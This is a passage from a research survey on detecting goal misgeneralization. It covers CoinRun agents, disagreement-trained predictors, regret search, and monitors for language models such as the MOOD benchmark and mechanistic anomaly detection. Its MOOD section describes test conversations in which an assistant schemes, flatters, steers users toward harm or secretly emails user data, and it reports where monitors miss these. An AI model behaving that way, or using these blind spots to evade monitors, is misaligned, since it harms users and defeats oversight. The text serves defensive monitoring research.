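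CoinRun is less suited to this method because each level gives either a single reward at the end or none. Suppose an agent collects the coin in 95% of ordinary levels and 80% of levels with a displaced coin. A rule that raises an alarm after five misses in 40 levels has a false alarm rate of about 5% and detects the change about 92% of the time. The rule can show that something has gone wrong with the agent, but only after the agent has missed five coins. Zollicoffer and colleagues make a similar objection to reward-based detection in high-stakes settings, where it may be too late to recover once the reward has fallen.

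*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates how much reward an agent should already have collected when it reaches a state, rather than how much it will collect later, and compares this with the actual amount. This could reveal a skipped reward in a game that gives rewards throughout. In CoinRun, the agent should have collected nothing before the final step, so an agent at a bare wall with no points matches the estimate, and the comparison doesn't detect the failure.

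A detector could instead predict whether the level is about to end, which requires no reward signal. If a predictor gives a 90% chance that the level will end at each step next to the wall, five steps without an ending would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the detector would raise an alarm almost immediately. This works only if the predictor has learned to associate the ending with the wall. If it has correctly learned that touching the coin ends the level, it will predict that the level continues at a bare wall, and the detector will raise no alarm.

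## Training models to disagree about the goal

Designers can train several predictors to fit the same training data but differ on new, unlabelled data, so that one might rely on the wall and another on the coin. They can then use disagreement between the predictors as a warning. Ordinary ensembles aren't trained to differ in this way, so their members tend to learn the same easy feature.

### Two ways to force a disagreement

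Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand. It can get every training image right by recognizing either the animal or the background, and a cow in a desert separates the two. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training images and unlabelled images from the new setting. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, to minimize

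Σ_i L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i)

The first term is the error of each head f_i on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps to predict the other. The third penalizes a head for predicting the same label for every unlabelled image. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

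A head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature, so training penalizes the mutual information between their answers instead of simply rewarding disagreement. With two equally common answers, mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the heads always agree or always disagree. It is 0 only if their answers are independent.

In the second stage, DivDis chooses one of the heads. It ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels a few of the top-ranked images, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

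Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using extra labels to choose the better network in the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy to only 36.0%, so the gain depended on training the heads to differ.

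Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the usual way. The second has to fit the same training data and pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input. With two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty is

−log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0))

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 3.9. If the second model switches to 0.99 for class 0, the penalty falls to about 0.02.

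In one test, each handwritten digit had its own color during training and a random color afterwards. An ordinary model classified 12.3% of the digits correctly, close to chance for ten digits, while the better D-BAT model classified 90.2% correctly. In a variant with digits 0 to 4, the unlabelled data contained only digits 5 to 9 in random colors, and D-BAT still raised accuracy from 27.1% to 90.1%. So the unlabelled data doesn't have to show the same objects as deployment, as long as it breaks the link between the two cues, here color and shape.

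D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on novel inputs. After training on five classes of photographs, ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout assigned a top probability above 0.9 to many images from another collection. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' top probabilities were below 0.7, and accuracy on familiar images fell only from 92% to 91.2%.

### What the unlabelled data have to show

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that when two features always match in training, the second model learns whichever one the first ignored. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which the features do not match. For CoinRun, these are frames with a coin away from the wall.

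Accuracy also depends on how often the two cues agree in the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this proportion in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. DivDis worked best when the cues agreed on half of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they never agreed. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods drop to chance accuracy as agreement approaches 100%.

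Unlabelled CoinRun levels would probably be close to that last case, because most frames in a test level look like training frames. If a displaced coin is on the screen in 30 of 1,000 frames, the coin and the wall give conflicting cues in at most 3% of them. Designers could pick out those frames, but only if they already knew that the coin's position mattered. (Nobody has tested either method on CoinRun frames in these studies.)

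A second predictor can also learn to disagree with the first by detecting which dataset a level comes from. Suppose the unlabelled levels have new wallpaper as well as displaced coins. The second predictor could match the first under the old wallpaper and disagree with it under the new one, without using the coin at all. The alarm would go off on every level with new wallpaper, including those with the coin at the wall. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when it is easier to tell the two datasets apart than to learn a different feature.

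Adding predictors doesn't solve the problem. In one of Benoit and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it used two, three, four or five models. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. The choice of network and pretraining mattered far more, with the best option beating the second best by 10 to 20 points. Forced disagreement therefore depends on which features a network learns easily.

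### Detecting an ambiguity without resolving it

An alarm can work even if none of the predictors has learned the intended goal. Suppose a level has coins on two ledges, so a coin-seeking player should jump at both. (Ordinary levels have one coin, but two make the point clearer.) Three predictors recommend the following:

| | First ledge | Second ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | Jump | Run |
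| Predictor B | Run | Jump |
| Predictor C | Run | Run |

Any two of the predictors agree on at most one ledge, so they are diverse, but none is right about both. A mentor who labelled the two ledges therefore could not pick a good predictor. The alarm would still go off at each ledge, because the predictors disagree there.

This is a small case of a result that Benoit and colleagues prove. For N unlabelled examples with two possible answers, there can be 2N − 1 predictors that agree pairwise on at most half the examples, while none is right on more than half. They conclude that choosing between predictors can't make up for the lack of a correct one. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants a corrected agent, but less serious for a designer who only wants to know when to call the mentor.

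Resolving the ambiguity, when it succeeds, is more useful than asking for help each time. In Trinh and Plaut's experiment, the mentor supplied one action per request, and the agent learned nothing from it. If one predictor identifies the coin as the goal and another identifies the wall, a single answer from the mentor could settle which goal to pursue in every later level.

Some recent methods concentrate on the alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, want it to go off only when a shift makes a classifier less accurate. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

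1. It trains a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible outputs, so that one network can supply many slightly different predictors.
2. On batches of familiar data, it samples predictors, measures how often each one contradicts the average prediction, and records the highest rate in each batch.
3. In deployment, it computes the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure exceeds a high percentile of the familiar ones.

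Under certain assumptions about the shift, the method provably detects harmful changes and tolerates harmless ones. In reported tests on photographs, tissue slides and hospital records, it raised few false alarms on harmless shifts, and its detection rates were competitive with those of other methods.

D3M would face two difficulties in CoinRun. Its sampled predictors differ only in the last layer, so if the earlier layers have discarded information about the coin, none of the predictors can respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the samples mostly agree with the average prediction, and they add randomness to make the samples differ. The method also evaluates whole batches. Even if every frame with a displaced coin caused a disagreement, 30 such frames in a batch of 1,000 would raise the disagreement rate by at most 3 percentage points, and the alarm would come only after the batch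 was complete.

Other successors change where the disagreement comes from. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads on a shared encoder to develop different biases on unlabelled data, then uses their disagreement to find outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) needs no data from deployment. It blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3 and trains the heads to classify the clean images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. This may help with degraded images, but blurring a CoinRun frame leaves the coin beside the wall, so it doesn't train the heads to disagree about the goal.

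*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some losses used in earlier work to maximize disagreement are not Bayes consistent, meaning that a model can minimize the loss without reaching the greatest possible disagreement. A detector trained with such a loss could therefore fail to raise an alarm even when the goal is ambiguous. The paper proposes a replacement loss and suggests that it could give methods such as D-BAT a sounder basis.

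### Two candidate rewards in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the idea to goal misgeneralization in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), generates candidate rewards instead of candidate actions.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. Each input contained the last two images and a grey bar encoding the action taken.

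The researchers tried two approaches. In the first, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each function, and chose the one that showed success. This choice, a single bit of information, identified the coin as the goal. The agent then trained on the test levels for 100,000 time steps, using the selected function as its reward. In the second, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two functions without asking anyone.

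They tested the agents on 50,000 further levels and compared them with a simple policy that moved or jumped right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

With so many levels, the standard error of each figure is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of levels does not explain the differences. They could still depend on the particular agents trained. Armstrong and colleagues report a more than fourfold improvement because they compare gains over random movement, which were 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE scored 12.57 points higher than the standard agent. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the title's claim to have solved goal misgeneralization is too strong. In at least one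 level, however, ACE turned back from the wall to get the coin, which the standard agent did not do.

Because the algorithm is proprietary, the paper does not explain the most important step, which is how the algorithm arrived at these two functions out of the many that fit the training rewards. A function that rewarded any yellow object, or any object with open ground to its right, might have fit equally well. A person who picks the picture with the coin cannot rule out these alternatives, because the picture shows only one example of what the chosen function rewards.

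Even a very capable agent may still need ACE when its past rewards fit two goals. It could try both goals, but that works only if the new level provides a reward and pursuing the wrong goal does no harm. It could also ask which goal is intended, but it would first have to detect the ambiguity, and reward on the training levels gives it no incentive to learn how.

Averaging the two functions is also prudent only in some environments. If the wall is harmless, an agent can reach it first and then go back for the coin. If the wall killed the character, the agent could achieve only one goal. Each would be worth half a point, so the agent might choose the nearer one.

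The paper uses the two functions to retrain the agent but doesn't test them as an alarm. Comparing the rewards directly would probably give a late warning, because the functions differ most when the character is already at the coin or the wall. An alarm at the divergence point would require training a policy for each function and comparing the policies' actions.

### Searching for levels with high regret

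Designers with a simulator can look for trouble before deployment, using the reward itself. For a policy π on a level θ, define

regret(π, θ) = best achievable return on θ − return of π on θ

Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and a policy always runs to the wall. On ordinary levels it gets the coin and its regret is 0. On a level where it runs past a coin on a ledge, its regret is 10. If one training level in 1,000 is like this, average regret is only 0.01 even though worst-case regret is 10, so correcting the policy would barely increase the average return that training maximizes.

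Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax regret training, which looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They prove two theorems about levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training that stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, it can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. That policy's return under the intended goal falls short of the best by more than βC, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and C is the minimum loss that defines them. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the shortfall exceeds 0.72. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not how likely training is to find it.

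The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because regret on the deployment levels can't exceed the worst-case regret, and the minimum is zero. A policy that sees the whole level could play every level optimally. In a game with a limited view, such as CoinRun, zero worst-case regret may be impossible, which would weaken the guarantee.

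The experiments used three grid mazes. In the first, a mouse sought cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels, where an agent that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting too many. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

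Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized the goal unless the proxy and intended goals diverged in about 10% of levels in the corner and key mazes, or 1% in the dish maze. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough to reduce the problem sharply, so the percentage needed varies by game.

Two methods approximated minimax regret. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also randomly changes stored levels. Both worked at 1% in the corner maze. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

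A program computed those exact returns by solving each maze, which is rarely possible elsewhere. The alternative is to estimate the best possible return on a level as the highest the agent has ever achieved there. If a level allows 3 points but the agent has never earned more than 1, and now averages 1, its estimated regret is 0 instead of 2. In the key maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on random levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that chests were so rare in the distinguishing levels that the agent seldom got a high return there by chance, so its estimated regret stayed low on the levels it most needed to train on.

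### What regret can single out

Unlike a novelty score, regret does not depend on how unusual a level looks. Regret is near zero when the agent gets the coin despite an unfamiliar background, but high when it runs past the coin, even if every object in the level is familiar. Researchers do not need to specify the proxy in advance, because a search for high-regret levels will find those where the coin has been moved, whether the agent has learned to seek the wall or to move right.

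Using regret also avoids wasting training on impossible levels. If rock surrounds the coin, every policy gets a return of zero, so regret is zero too. A search for the lowest return would keep selecting such levels, and the paper shows that training against the lowest return can permit goal misgeneralization for this reason. But high regret can also come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

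Calculating regret requires the true reward. If the software mistakenly awarded 10 points for touching the wall, a policy that ran to the wall would have zero regret on a level with a displaced coin, and the search would then reinforce the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on levels that distinguish the two goals, but note that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

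The search also needs a generator that can produce levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. The original CoinRun generator put every coin at the end, so even its highest-regret level would have had a coin beside a wall. In the mazes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original training set had no such levels, but only if its random changes could create them.

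Regret usually can't be used to monitor a deployed agent, because neither the reward nor the best achievable return is available for the level it is playing. Disagreement training doesn't need a reward in the new setting, but it does need examples of that setting.

### When the examples come too late

Those examples may be available only after the agent starts to fail. ACE's first stage used short stretches of play, but its 100,000 steps of practice on test levels amount to about 500 levels of 200 steps each. If the wall were deadly, an agent that still tended to run right could die many times before it learned to go for the coin.

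Designers can collect unlabelled data without putting the agent in charge. They could record the screen while a mentor plays the first new levels, or use frames from one cautious deployment to train the alarm for others. This works for a lasting change, such as a new batch of levels in which coins can be anywhere, but it doesn't help with a change that occurs only once, or with the first level in which a change appears.

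Designers could also make the examples themselves by pasting coins into random places in training frames. They would have to think of moving the coin, and if they had a simulator, they could then train the agent on such levels instead. Pasted images are more useful where designers can picture a change but can't simulate what happens next. Designers don't have to label the images with rewards or correct actions to make predictors disagree, and the mentor can supply the right answer when the alarm goes off.

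## Novelty detection and misaligned behaviour in language models

Developers of language models also have to catch failures that nobody thought to put in the training data. Many of them run a guard model alongside the main one to estimate the probability that each conversation is unsafe. Because a guard model learns from labelled examples, it may misjudge kinds of failure that are missing from those examples. An OOD detector needs no examples of the failure, so it might catch some of what the guard model misses.

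Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this combination with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Existing guard models were unsuitable because their developers had trained them on vast collections of safety failures, so any known failure might already have been in their training data.

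### How MOOD is built

The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The users' requests come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. A language model instructed to show a certain degree of harmful intent wrote the replies, and a second model judged how harmful each reply was.

Four of the test sets contain requests that differ from those in training:

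- Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, for example by writing it in a cipher.
- In the missing-tools set, the assistant pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist, or claims that a failed tool call succeeded.
- In the hidden-tools set, it secretly makes tool calls that nobody asked for, such as emailing a user's data to a third party.
- In the insecure-code set, it writes code with security holes.

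The other three sets pair unfamiliar replies with ordinary requests from the same source as the training set. In the scheming set, the assistant writes out a plan to cause harm without being caught. In the sycophancy set, it flatters the user extravagantly and puts agreement before truth. In the controlling set, it steers the user toward harmful actions.

To check that the failures were absent from the guard models' training data, Feng and colleagues had a judge model look for the defining property of each test set. The judge found the property in at least 92.8% of the conversations sampled from each test set, and in 0.3% to 7.8% of the training data, depending on the property. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training-data matches to the judge's errors. The 7.8% figure is for controlling replies, so that set may be less novel than the others.

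### Combining a guard model with a detector

The paper compares four types of OOD detector:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores.
- A perplexity score, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations finds the words of a new conversation hard to predict.
- The Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and its activations on safe training conversations.
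- A model trained to follow instructions, which states in words how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable.

The ensemble replaces the single guard model. For the others, the combined score of a conversation x is a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

Suppose, for illustration, that the guard model gives two conversations the same low score of −2, but their Mahalanobis distances are 60 and 90. With λ = 0.1, the combined scores are 4 and 7, so a threshold of 5 flags only the more distant one. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, without using any unfamiliar ones. They then set the threshold so that it falsely flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

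The table shows recall, the percentage of misaligned conversations flagged, for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Unfamiliar part | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Request | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | Request | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tools | Request | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
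| Insecure code | Request | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | Reply | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | Reply | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | Reply | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report in their summary that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. The figures in their main results are 38.8% and 45.7%, but the second is 44.8% in an appendix comparing several thresholds. These averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which every version in the table had a recall of about 91%. Across only the seven unfamiliar sets, average recall was 31.3% for the guard model alone and 39.2% with both detectors. The gain on unfamiliar conversations was therefore slightly larger than the one reported in the summary, but the resulting recall was lower.

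A developer could get a similar gain by accepting more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, nearly the same as the combination at 1%. Adding the detectors to a small guard model worked about as well as using a much larger one. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detector.

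The ensemble averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model. Feng and colleagues found that its members' outputs were highly correlated, so there was little disagreement to detect, as with agents that have all learned to run to the wall.

### Familiar requests with a changed objective

The sets with ordinary requests are most similar to the displaced-coin case, because the situation looks normal and the assistant competently does something its designers did not want. In one controlling example, a user asks how to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant suggests exaggerating, claiming the item was a gift, and making a scene.

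The scheming replies are easier to recognize. In the published example, a labelled scratchpad before the answer states the harmful plan, so a detector could flag the format without detecting the change of objective. Sycophantic and controlling replies have no such scratchpad. Adding both detectors raised recall on these two sets by 10.0 and 7.0 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points on jailbreaks, where the request often looks unusual.

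Even this task is easier than detecting the divergence point in CoinRun, because the monitor has the assistant's finished reply and can use the action as well as the situation. It could still block a flattering answer before the user reads it. But if the assistant has already emailed someone's data, an alarm at the end of the conversation comes too late. MOOD scores whole conversations and doesn't measure how early a monitor could raise an alarm.

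With both detectors, the monitor flagged less than 3% of each of the tool and code sets, which is surprising because those conversations look very different from ordinary chat. Perplexity is weak here because only a few tokens are anomalous and averaging over the conversation dilutes them. If ten tokens in a 300-token conversation are each 5 units more surprising than usual (measured as negative log-probability), the average rises by only 0.17. If flattery makes 150 tokens each 1 unit more surprising, the average rises by 0.5, although no single token stands out as much.

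The Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better on tools and code, but it too missed over 90% of each set. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training set. The CoinRun agent's activations may have lost information about the coin in this way. Feng and colleagues also plotted the activations of the largest Qwen guard model and found that the distance helped most on the sets farthest from the familiar conversations. But they measured improvement relative to the guard model's own recall, so a rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code counts as infinite. In percentage points, recall rose most on jailbreaks.

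Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili and measured how many the monitors flagged. The guard model alone flagged none, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Mahalanobis distance therefore responded strongly to a change of language that had no bearing on the assistant's objective, but hardly responded when an assistant lied about its tools.

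Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced those false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. This is encouraging for developers who can review false alarms and add the harmless ones to the training data. But MOOD contains no misaligned conversations in Swahili, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would still flag one after training on safe ones. Combining the guard model with a model's stated uncertainty raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

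Training on more kinds of failure is an alternative to novelty detection, but it had mixed results. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven failure types and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained separate models that each saw one extra failure type, and counted a conversation as detected if any of them flagged it. Training on all six together raised recall on scheming from 58.4% to 81.6%, but lowered it on jailbreaks from 68.6% to 61.2%. The jointly trained model's recall on insecure code was only 1.9%.

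### Looking for a different internal reason

MOOD's detectors mostly score what a conversation looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, instead examines how a model arrives at its output. Developers record what happens inside the network on a set of trusted cases, where they are satisfied with the model's behavior. During deployment, a detector flags an output if the network appears to have produced it for a different reason than in the trusted cases, even when the input and output look ordinary.

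EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested novelty detection on "quirky" language models. The researchers trained each model to answer as accurately as it could when a prompt named Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. The rule often, but not always, gave the accurate answer. One set of prompts asked whether Alice or Bob thought a city's population exceeded some number. The researchers trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell her hard questions from Bob's.

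In the original version, the average AUROC was 0.95. But Alice's name appeared in every normal prompt and Bob's in every anomalous one, so a detector could succeed by responding to the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They trained the detector on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested it on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's just because the name was new. Detection got worse on most datasets, and much worse on some.

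The researchers compared scores computed from several kinds of features. Some used activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a component's activation were replaced, for example by its average. To a first approximation, the effect is the change in the component's output multiplied by the gradient of that preference:

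ΔS ≈ (o′ − o)ᵀ · ∂S/∂o

Here o is the component's normal output, o′ is the replacement, and S is the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". Two answers can have similar activations but depend on different components, so in principle this method comes closer to identifying why the model gave each answer.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
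| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The figures are average AUROCs on two open language models. In EleutherAI's earlier report, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on Mistral. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbors. Quantum entropy has an advantage over the other methods because it also uses unlabelled test prompts, including Bob's, to find directions in which the test data vary unusually. It therefore suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases over time better than one who has to catch the first case.

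EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently outperformed methods that use only activations. Activation and attribution features did better on different tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.568 and the local outlier factor on attribution had one of 0.925. On a sentiment task, the figures were 0.687 and 0.434. Combining the two kinds of feature did not improve average performance.

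### Where the detectors failed

Averages by dataset show how much the results depended on the task and the model:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks (range) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
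| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the low figures have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The science questions also had an extreme and unintended shift, with over 99% of the easy training answers being "true" and over 99% of the hard test answers being "false". The result on the populations task is more troubling, because Llama did learn Bob's rule there and the detectors still did no better than chance.

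EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of this variation to how far apart the two modes are in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was only weakly related to the separation between the model's outputs for the two characters (R² = 0.09). A model can therefore change its behavior without a comparable change in its activations. The team called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

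High scores are also open to doubt, because a detector may be responding only to a Bob-like name and not to a change in reasoning. The new names were unfamiliar to the detector but not to the language model, which had trained on all 32 and could have learned which group each belonged to. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn different behavior for Bob on modular addition, yet its detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878 on that task, so they may have detected only the type of name.

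The detectors also worked about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would give the same answer. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed. Such detectors could therefore warn that the model had switched to another rule before the switch did any harm.

Goal misgeneralization need not involve a switch, however. A CoinRun agent that runs to the wall in deployment was already running to the wall in training. If its designers use ordinary levels as the trusted data, they record the proxy at work and label it normal. A perfect detector of new internal reasons would then raise no alarm when the agent ran past the coin, because the reason would be the same as before. Mechanistic anomaly detection would work only if the designers had trusted cases in which the agent really pursued the coin. (This is an inference from the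 method, which EleutherAI did not test on CoinRun.)

### Confidence in an answer

A language model also assigns probabilities to its answers, and these could serve as a simpler warning. In a 2025 study, Plaut and colleagues gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of each model's top answer. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. Earlier work found that models without further training for conversation are generally well calibrated, but that chat models are not. Plaut and colleagues found that more capable chat models were no better calibrated than less capable ones.

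Chat models still tended to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. This is compatible with poor calibration. For example, a model that gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate right from wrong perfectly.

These questions have a single correct answer, and the prompt tells the model to find it. Since the goal is already fixed, the probability reflects uncertainty about the answer. Similarly, the uncertainty of Li and colleagues' image classifiers concerned only which known label to choose.

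Suppose a chat model may have learned either to tell the truth or to please the user. When the truth is also what the user hopes to hear, both goals lead to the same answer, and the model may give that answer a probability of 0.98 even if its designers don't know which goal it has learned. If the user states a mistaken belief, a model that has learned only to please may confirm it with the same probability. As with the action scores in CoinRun, the top probability would reveal the conflict between the goals only if the model had learned something of both.

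One of the detectors in EleutherAI's experiments rephrased each question and measured how much the model's answer shifted, on the theory that a less confident model's answers would shift more. Its average AUROC for telling Bob's mode from Alice's was 0.506, almost exactly chance.

Developers can also ask a model to consider its goal directly. Plaut describes a study in which Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents to quit a task in several situations, including when they needed more information about what to do. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, the instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Plaut notes that the study doesn't show whether quitting itself helped or whether any reminder about safety would have worked as well. The study also didn't test whether the agents quit when a proxy and the intended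 goal diverged.

### Evidence of goal misgeneralization in language models

MOOD tests whether a monitor recognizes misaligned conversations, whatever caused them. The quirky models learned Bob's rule because the researchers trained them on it. Neither demonstrates goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal that a proxy goal fits as well as the intended goal does.

In their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it an expression without unknowns, it still asked at least one unnecessary question, such as what 6 was, before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". An expression made only of numbers looks like a simpler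 version of the examples, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might well miss it. But the examples were part of a prompt, so the case shows little about goals that a model acquires over months of training.

Sycophancy in deployed models is a more consequential candidate for goal misgeneralization, but it may instead be specification gaming. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that sycophancy can arise when developers train a model on users' feedback. If users reward flattery, the training signal is flawed, and the result is specification gaming. It would be goal misgeneralization only if honest and flattering answers had earned equal reward in training and diverged later. To tell which occurred, we need to know what the developers rewarded.

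### What "novel" means when the training data are secret

Plaut notes that the training data for most large language models is not public, and suggests using uncertainty as a stand-in when nobody can measure distribution shift directly. But a language model's confidence in an answer can differ from its confidence about a goal.

Without the training data, an outside researcher can't be sure which test conversations are new to the model, and wrong labels distort the results. Suppose that 30% of the test conversations labelled novel closely resemble conversations from training. A detector that scored every truly novel conversation above every familiar one, but couldn't tell the mislabelled conversations from the other familiar ones, would have an AUROC of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 1, because the researcher would count correct decisions about familiar conversations as errors. The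 labels also go out of date, since developers are likely to train the next generation of models on any failure that a benchmark makes public.

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their guard models' safety training because they control that training, but the underlying language models had already been trained on vast amounts of other text, which may well include jailbreaks, insecure code and stories about scheming machines. They accept that some of their test sets are not novel when this earlier text is counted. They argue that a model learns which behavior is acceptable mainly from the later stages of training, so a failure missing from those stages can count as novel.

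By that standard, a conversation can be novel even if the model has read thousands like it. The pretraining text might contain many users with mistaken beliefs, and many replies that correct or flatter them. But if later training never included a case where honesty and approval required different replies, the reward would not have determined which reply the model should give when a user first presented such a case. To identify that user's message as novel, a detector would need a record of which choices the reward had determined, not just a list of the texts the model had read.

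## What guarantees for help-seeking assume about similarity

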